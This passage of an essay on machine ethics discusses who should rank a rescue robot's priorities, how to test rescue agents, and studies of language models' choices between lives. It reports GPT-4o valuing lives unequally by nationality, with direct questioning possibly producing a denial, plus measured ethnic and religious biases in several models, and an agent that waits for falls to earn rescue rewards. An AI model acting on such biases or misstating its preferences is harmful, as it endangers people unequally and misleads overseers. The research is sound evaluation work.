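Dargasz intends people to replace her program as the judge. Jahn and colleagues leave it open whether their "Moral Advisor" is a single overseer, a committee of experts or a system of norms for a particular field. Dargasz insists that not just anyone may impose their convictions on the robot. She also warns against relying on public opinion, because it may rest on vague intuitions and because this would make popularity the test of what is right. She suggests drawing on research into voting and public deliberation, involving ethicists, and starting the agent with some widely accepted rules instead of none.

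Even if a machine did the judging in the river example, somebody would have to choose the program's ranking. Some people might still prefer to leave the judging to a machine. In *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, participants mentioned freedom from bias more often for autonomous programs than for human decision-makers.

A committee reduces the risk of one person's prejudice, but it can create a circle even if every member is consistent. Suppose a child, the swimmer assigned to the robot and a person the robot has pushed are all in the water, and three members rank them as follows:

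- Member 1: child, assigned swimmer, pushed person.
- Member 2: assigned swimmer, pushed person, child.
- Member 3: pushed person, child, assigned swimmer.

The committee ranks the child above the assigned swimmer, the assigned swimmer above the pushed person, and the pushed person above the child, each by two votes to one. If it votes on corrections case by case, the agent will eventually record all three results. The agent's rule for extending the ranking will then place each person above the other two. The next time it must choose between any two of them, it will recognise no obligation to either.

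The committee should therefore agree on a complete ranking before the robot goes into service. The people who swim in the river or walk beside it have the best claim to a say in the ranking, since they bear the risk and don't yet know who will be in danger. The robot's operator has a weaker claim because it wants to make deliveries and avoid liability. Lifeguards know better than either group how long a swimmer can last and what a competent rescue looks like. They could correct how the robot carries out a rescue, but any change to the ranking would go back to the body that adopted it.

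## Testing whom the agent saves

After a town agrees on a ranking and trains a robot to follow it, testers still have to check whom the robot pulls from the river. Counting rescues isn't enough, because a robot that always saves Anna can have the same total as one that always saves Ben. Testers need scenes that differ in only one feature, and a record of whom the robot saved, in what order and after how many steps.

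### Changing one feature at a time

Suppose Anna is two steps west of the robot and Ben is five steps east. Each can stay afloat for 15 steps, and the robot pulls people out on arrival. The tester swaps the two people, shortens a time limit or adds a person, then runs the scene again. The table shows what four agents would do, calculated from their objectives. The "most survivors" agent saves as many people as it can and breaks ties by total waiting time.

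| Scene | Nearest first | Per-rescue reward, discount 0.8 | Most survivors | Assigned to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scene | Anna, then Ben | Anna, then Ben | Anna, then Ben | Ben, then Anna |
| Anna and Ben swapped | Ben, then Anna | Ben, then Anna | Ben, then Anna | Ben, then Anna |
| Ben's limit cut to 8 steps | Anna only | Anna only | Ben, then Anna | Ben, then Anna |
| Anna's limit cut to 8 as well | Anna only | Anna only | Anna only | Ben only |
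| The same, with Carla next to Ben | Anna only | Ben and Carla | Ben and Carla | Ben and Carla |

When both limits are 8, every agent saves exactly one person, so counting the people saved would not show that one agent abandons Anna and the others abandon Ben. The nearest-first agent and the agent with the per-rescue reward act differently only in the scene with Carla, where going east earns slightly more than going west (0.655 versus 0.640).

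The tester should write down the expected result before each run and include some changes that ought to make no difference, such as reordering the program's list of people. If reordering the list changes who gets rescued, the robot's choice depends on an arbitrary detail of the software. If the robot can't see how long Ben has left, it will act the same way after the tester shortens his time limit, and a new ranking wouldn't fix that.

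One run per scene is enough if both the robot and the world are deterministic, but a robot that chooses by lottery must be tested repeatedly in the same scene. A tester needs about 90 independent runs to have a 90% chance of distinguishing a coin toss from a lottery that sends the robot east two times in three, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

### One assigned victim and four others

The fullest recent test of this kind uses planning agents, which don't learn from reward. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) tested five of them on the same 1,000 random scenes. Each scene is a 20-by-20 grid with five victims, five 4-by-4 hazard zones, and a safe haven in one corner. A user assigns the agent one victim. The agent has to pick up a victim within 45 time units and can carry two at once. A victim counts as rescued only when the agent delivers them to the haven.

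All five agents start with the same plan, but they differ in when they may change it:

- The amoral agent goes to the assigned victim and ignores hazards and everybody else.
- The utilitarian agent also diverts to other victims within five cells if picking them up raises its score.
- The deontic agent sticks to the assignment but stays out of hazard zones.
- The utilitarian-deontic agent diverts like the utilitarian one and stays out of hazard zones.
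- The dutiful agent does the same, but diverts only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time.

Entering a hazard zone always counts as breaking a norm. In one version of the experiment it also adds five units of time per cell, and in the other it adds none.

| Agent | Assigned victim saved, no time penalty | Assigned victim saved, with time penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | 1.000 | 0.726 |
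| Utilitarian | 0.633 | Lowest of the five |
| Deontic | 0.811 | 0.813 |
| Utilitarian-deontic | 0.507 | Low, but above the utilitarian |
| Dutiful | 0.811 | 0.812 |

The penalty hurts the amoral agent because that agent takes the short route through the hazards and arrives late. The deontic agent's longer route is often faster, so the amoral agent, which pursues only the assignment, fulfils it less often than the deontic agent, which also follows a rule. Without the penalty, the deontic agent loses this advantage.

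With the penalty, the dutiful agent rescued the most victims on average, followed by the utilitarian-deontic agent and then the utilitarian one. Without it, the dutiful agent rescued 1.540 victims per scene and the utilitarian-deontic agent 1.361. Of the four unassigned victims in each scene, the dutiful agent saved an average of 0.729 and the utilitarian-deontic agent 0.854. The assigned victim therefore had an 81 percent chance of rescue with the dutiful agent and 51 percent with the utilitarian-deontic agent. An unassigned victim had a slightly better chance with the utilitarian-deontic agent, about 21 percent compared with 18 percent.

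The deontic, utilitarian-deontic and dutiful agents left behind every victim inside a hazard zone, because an agent has to be in a victim's cell to pick them up and these three never moved into a hazard zone in any scene. If the scenes scatter victims evenly over the grid, about 18 percent of them are in hazard zones, which would explain nearly all of the gap between 0.811 and 1.000. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe these zones as areas of fire, smoke, flooding or unstable structures, and people inside them may need help most. The average hides this pattern, but moving the assigned victim one cell across the edge of a zone would reveal it.

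### Would a far-sighted agent save fewer?

It would be easy to read these results as evidence that an agent should keep its commitments because maximising costs lives. The experiment doesn't support that, because the utilitarian agents in it can't see past the next pick-up. They compare the current state with the state just after a diversion, using the score

$$U = 100 \cdot \text{rescued} + 50 \cdot \text{carrying} - 100 \cdot \text{dead} - \text{hazard exposure} - \text{time}$$

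Suppose John is the assigned victim, 40 steps away with 45 time units left, and Sheila is four steps away in the opposite direction. Picking her up adds 50 points and takes four time units, so the score rises by 46 and the agent diverts. It would then reach John after 48 steps in total, three too late. His death subtracts 100 points, but it happens long after the agent evaluates the diversion, so it doesn't affect the decision.

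A far-sighted agent would compare whole missions. With the same information and the same hazard rule, it could choose any plan the dutiful agent could, so its best plan could never score lower. It also wouldn't save fewer people to save time, because once all deadlines have passed, rescuing a victim instead of leaving them to die is worth 200 points, more than any sensible route on this grid would save in time. A far-sighted maximiser would therefore save at least as many victims as the dutiful agent, and probably more.

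The agent might still abandon John, the person it was assigned to save. If it can save either him or Sheila but not both, the two rescues are worth the same and Sheila's takes less time. The score doesn't depend on who has been assigned. A designer who wants the assignment to break ties could add a bonus of about 100 points for saving John. That would outweigh a longer journey, but saving two other people would still come first, at 400 points against 300. A bonus well above 200 would put John ahead of two others. The designer has to base the size of the bonus on the moral case for keeping an assignment, which the experiment can't supply.

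The comparison between the dutiful and the utilitarian-deontic agent has another weakness, because the two differ in more than the check on John's deadline. The dutiful agent may make only one extra rescue per mission, so it always keeps a place free for John. The utilitarian-deontic agent may divert twice, which fills its vehicle before it reaches him. Some of its failures may come from lack of space rather than lateness. An agent limited to one diversion, but without the deadline check, would show how much each difference contributes.

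Even so, the dutiful rule is easier to apply. A far-sighted agent has to know where all the victims are and how long each can survive, and the number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of victims. The dutiful agent only has to check whether it can still reach one person in time.

### Two agents in the bridge world

Dargasz's thesis compares the reason-based agent with the agent she trained by ethical embedding, which weights moral rewards heavily enough to outrank the delivery. Both agents delivered the package in all 1,000 test episodes.

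| | Reason-based agent | Agent trained by ethical embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with somebody in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Rescue rewards | 631 | 874 |
| Pushes | 44 | 0 |

Each agent earned as many rescue rewards as there were episodes with somebody in the water, and Dargasz reports that the reason-based agent never failed to make a rescue. The second agent appears to have saved 243 more people and harmed nobody, but the gap in rescues comes from how often people fell in before the episode ended. The reason-based agent often delivered its package, which ended the episode, before the person on the lower shore reached the dangerous tile, so the fall never happened in the simulation.

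If the run had continued, that person would have fallen in a few steps later, while the robot stood on the delivery tile. According to the coordinates in the thesis, this tile is seven steps from the dangerous one, and a person stays afloat for 15 steps, so the robot would probably have had time to turn back. A better comparison would let each run continue until everyone had either passed the danger or come out of the water.

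The agents do differ in how often they push people, and the difference matches the ranking. The reason-based agent detected 44 conflicts between rescuing and not pushing, and it pushed somebody 44 times. The other agent waited one step for the bridge to clear and still arrived in time. In this world, then, each push gained about one step, and none saved a life that waiting would have lost. Someone who thinks rescuing should come first can accept the ranking and still consider these pushes pointless.

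The reason-based agent's results were similar on a larger map, a 9 by 9 grid with four people and three bridges. It earned 568 rescue rewards in 577 episodes with somebody in the water, and pushed 40 times. The other agent has no result for this map because the program that calculates its ethical weight had not finished after two hours.

### Waiting for someone to fall

Without being asked to, the agent trained by ethical embedding also walked to the spot where the person on the lower shore always fell in, waited there, and pulled them out after the fall. It delivered the package afterwards. This is why so many more falls happened during its episodes.

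Dargasz regards the agent's waiting next to a dangerous place as overfitting, meaning that the agent has learned a peculiarity of its training scene that will not hold elsewhere. If people fell in at random places, waiting at one of them would delay the delivery and help hardly anybody. One could still count the waiting in the agent's favour, since a lifeguard who stands next to a dangerous place is doing the job well, and Dargasz grants that it may look morally preferable in this particular world.

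Her experiments support her claim. She trained both agents in a world with the danger spot on the lower shore and then moved it to a bridge. The table gives rescue rewards and, after the slash, the number of episodes in which somebody was in the water.

| | Reason-based agent | Agent trained by ethical embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Spot where it was during training | 536 / 537 | 877 / 877 |
| Spot moved, no retraining | 99 / 396 | 61 / 791 |
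| Spot moved, after retraining | 417 / 396 | 817 / 817 |

Both agents failed badly after the move, earning about one reward for every four such episodes in one case and one for every thirteen in the other. The reason-based agent's modular design didn't prevent the failure, but it made the repair easier. That agent needed only a new rescue network, while the other needed a new ethical weight and complete retraining.

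The 417 rewards in 396 episodes show a flaw in the measure. The robot earns a reward each time it empties the river, which can happen twice in one episode. An episode with two rewards could therefore offset one with a drowning, and the totals would still match. A log with one line per person would prevent this.

Moving the danger spot doesn't test whether the waiting agent would prevent a fall. It saw somebody walking towards a place where they were certain to fall, and its reward gave it no reason to stop them. A tester could add a gate that the agent can close in front of the dangerous tile. If the agent is rewarded for rescues, it earns nothing by closing the gate, but it earns a reward if it waits for the person to fall in and then pulls them out. If it is instead penalized for every step that somebody spends in the water, closing the gate gives it the smallest penalty. An agent that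 leaves the gate open has learned to favor rescuing people over keeping them safe, even if it pulls them out quickly.

### Priorities that fit only the training scene

Dargasz argues that the agent's priorities were overfitted too. Neither agent could see how long a person had left in the water, but the limit was the same in every training episode, so the agent trained by ethical embedding could learn from its rewards that waiting one step did no harm. It then behaved as if not pushing mattered more than reaching a rescue quickly. That priority works when people stay afloat for 15 steps, but if they stayed afloat only long enough for the agent to reach them directly, waiting would let someone drown.

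The judge who taught the reason-based agent its ranking is supposed to know nothing about the time limit, so the ranking can't depend on it. Dargasz sees this as an advantage in principle over agents that learn their priorities from expected rewards, but acknowledges that training those agents on many different time limits would also stop them from relying on any one limit.

Her argument establishes less than it seems to. A ranking that ignores the time limit also ignores it when it matters, and this ranking produced 44 unnecessary pushes in the scene for which the judge had taught it. The comparison is also incomplete. She moved the reason-based agent to worlds with random drowning, where it kept to its ranking, but she didn't test the other agent there because ethical embedding doesn't carry over to such worlds. The reason-based agent was certain to keep its ranking when the odds changed,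 since its rules contain no odds.

Two scenes would test the claim. In both, Anna is on the bridge, and the robot can reach Ben at step 5 if it pushes her or at step 6 if it waits. Ben lasts 15 steps in the first scene but drowns right after step 5 in the second. An agent that has learned the long limit waits in both scenes and loses Ben in the second. The reason-based agent pushes Anna in both, though it doesn't need to in the first. Only an agent that can observe or estimate how long Ben has left can wait in the first scene and push in the second.

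### Do rescue counts measure moral performance?

In her tests with random drowning, Dargasz also counted pushes. Every run started with one person in the water and another on the bridge in the robot's way. Half the time, a collision pushed the person on the bridge into the water. The table gives the total pushes in 1,000 runs at each probability of drowning.

| Chance of drowning at each step | Rescue rewards | Pushes |
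|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 761 | 456 |
| 11 percent | 719 | 458 |
| 30 percent | 413 | 450 |

The first two totals imply that a rescue took the robot between two and three steps. At that distance, one extra percentage point of risk should reduce rescues by about 20 in 1,000 runs. The observed drop was 42, but chance could explain the difference.

According to Dargasz, the fall from 761 to 413 doesn't show that the agent behaved worse morally. In each run, the agent had the same reason to attempt the rescue and acted on that reason, and it couldn't control its chance of success. Judging it by the number of survivors would assume that right actions are those with the best expected results, an assumption her approach was meant to avoid. She would rather examine whether the agent's reasons are good and whether its actions follow from them.

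One way to test the agent's choices is the Ethical Turing Test, in which people judge whether a machine's decisions are ethically adequate. Critics object that the test treats the machine as a black box. Dargasz replies that observers of her agent could inspect its reasoning as well as its behaviour.

Dargasz's view has some merit, since people don't usually blame a lifeguard for a drowning that nobody could have prevented. But if a test checks only whether the agent follows its judge, an agent that follows a terrible judge will get a perfect score. Dargasz partly concedes this, allowing that bad results may lead the judge to reconsider the ranking and that the failures at 30 percent may make people resent it. Rescue counts are therefore a poor measure of whether the robot obeyed its rules, but they do give us reason to question the rules.

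For that purpose, her counts need more detail. In almost half the runs, the robot had pushed a second person into the river, but the totals don't separate deaths of people who fell in from deaths of people the robot pushed. Somebody who thinks that killing is worse than letting die would judge the ranking very differently depending on which group accounted for most of the deaths. A display of the robot's reasons doesn't supply this information either, because it shows the obligation to rescue but not who died.

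### What language models choose

Researchers have also put choices between lives to language models, in words. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, described two states of the world and told a model to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picks the first option comes out as undecided. From many such answers they estimated a utility for each outcome, with some random variation to allow for inconsistent replies. Each outcome $i$ has an average utility $m_i$ and a variance $v_i$. The gap between two outcomes, measured against the variation in both, is

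$$d = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}$$

The cumulative normal distribution turns this gap into the probability that the model prefers $x$ to $y$. A gap of 0 gives 50 percent, and a gap of 1 gives about 84 percent.

To compare lives, they varied the number of people $N$ from each country $X$ and fitted a curve:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Setting two utility curves equal gives an exchange rate. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. The model also ranked American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. Mazeika and colleagues note that asking the same model directly may produce a denial of any such preference.

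The exchange rate sounds more dramatic than the preference behind it may be. On a logarithmic curve, going from one life to ten adds as much utility as going from ten to a hundred. If both countries have the same slope $a$, a rate of ten to one means that one Japanese life has a utility $2.3a$ higher than one American life. With $a = 1$ and a variance of 1 for each outcome, the model would choose the Japanese person 95 percent of the time. With $a = 0.2$ it would do so only 63 percent of the time, and the exchange rate would still be ten to one. A model that pays little attention to numbers can therefore produce extreme rates from a slight leaning. (These values of $a$ are illustrations and don't come from the paper.)

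A more direct criticism is that allowing only two answers can make a model appear to have a preference when it has none. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison between countries with a neutral option, and GPT-4o then consistently valued all lives equally. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that the effect of such options varies greatly between models. When 24 models could answer "equal preference" or "depends", the share of stated preferences that were neutral ranged from 48.2 to 100 percent.

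This criticism applies less to a rescue robot. A robot that can reach either Anna or Ben but not both must choose one, so a slight leaning that disappears when a neutral answer such as "equal preference" is available could decide every close case. Although the forced question is a poor guide to what a model values, it may be a fair guide to whom the model would save when nothing else decides the choice.

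A third option that the robot could carry out would be more informative. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) tested such an option by asking models to allocate care between two patients who differed only in culpability, while also allowing them to answer "decide randomly". Models overwhelmingly chose the random option. The study then changed its label to "flip a coin", "leave it to chance" or "decline to choose". The option remained popular under every wording that gave the patients equal chances. It was less popular under "decline to choose", though models still picked it in a majority of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite picked it every time, whatever the label. The study also reports that models readily choose between patients who differ in attributes that seem legitimate grounds for priority, so they were not simply avoiding hard decisions.

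Results for ethnic groups are less reassuring. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) measured how often models decided for and against members of a group in dilemmas that didn't spell out the consequences. DeepSeek V3.2 decided for Hispanic people in 9.7 percent of cases and against them in 25.6 percent, a gap far larger than the margins of error. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap ranged from 4.1 percentage points against Hispanic people to 7.3 in favour of Muslims, and for Gemini 3 Flash, from 6.7 against Black people to 4.8 in favour of Muslims. Several of the smaller differences are within the margins of error. These models don't show the steep national ranking reported for GPT-4o, but the questions differ too much for a direct comparison.

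Wording can also affect the answers. If 300 people have a deadly disease, saying that 100 are saved describes the same outcome as saying that 200 die. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses pairs of prompts like these, which differ in one feature, to check whether a model's choices stay the same. A tester could do the same with the river case by describing Anna and Ben to a model, then swapping their nationalities and changing nothing else.

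A model's written answers may differ from what it does when it controls a robot. Mazeika and colleagues came closer to testing this by asking open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility a little over 60 percent of the time, so the estimates often failed to predict even a written answer. A model that replies "flip a coin" may also pick the same direction every time when it has to choose one. The tester would have to connect the model to the simulated robot, give it access to a random number generator, run each scene and its swapped version about 90 times, and record whom the robot rescues from the water.
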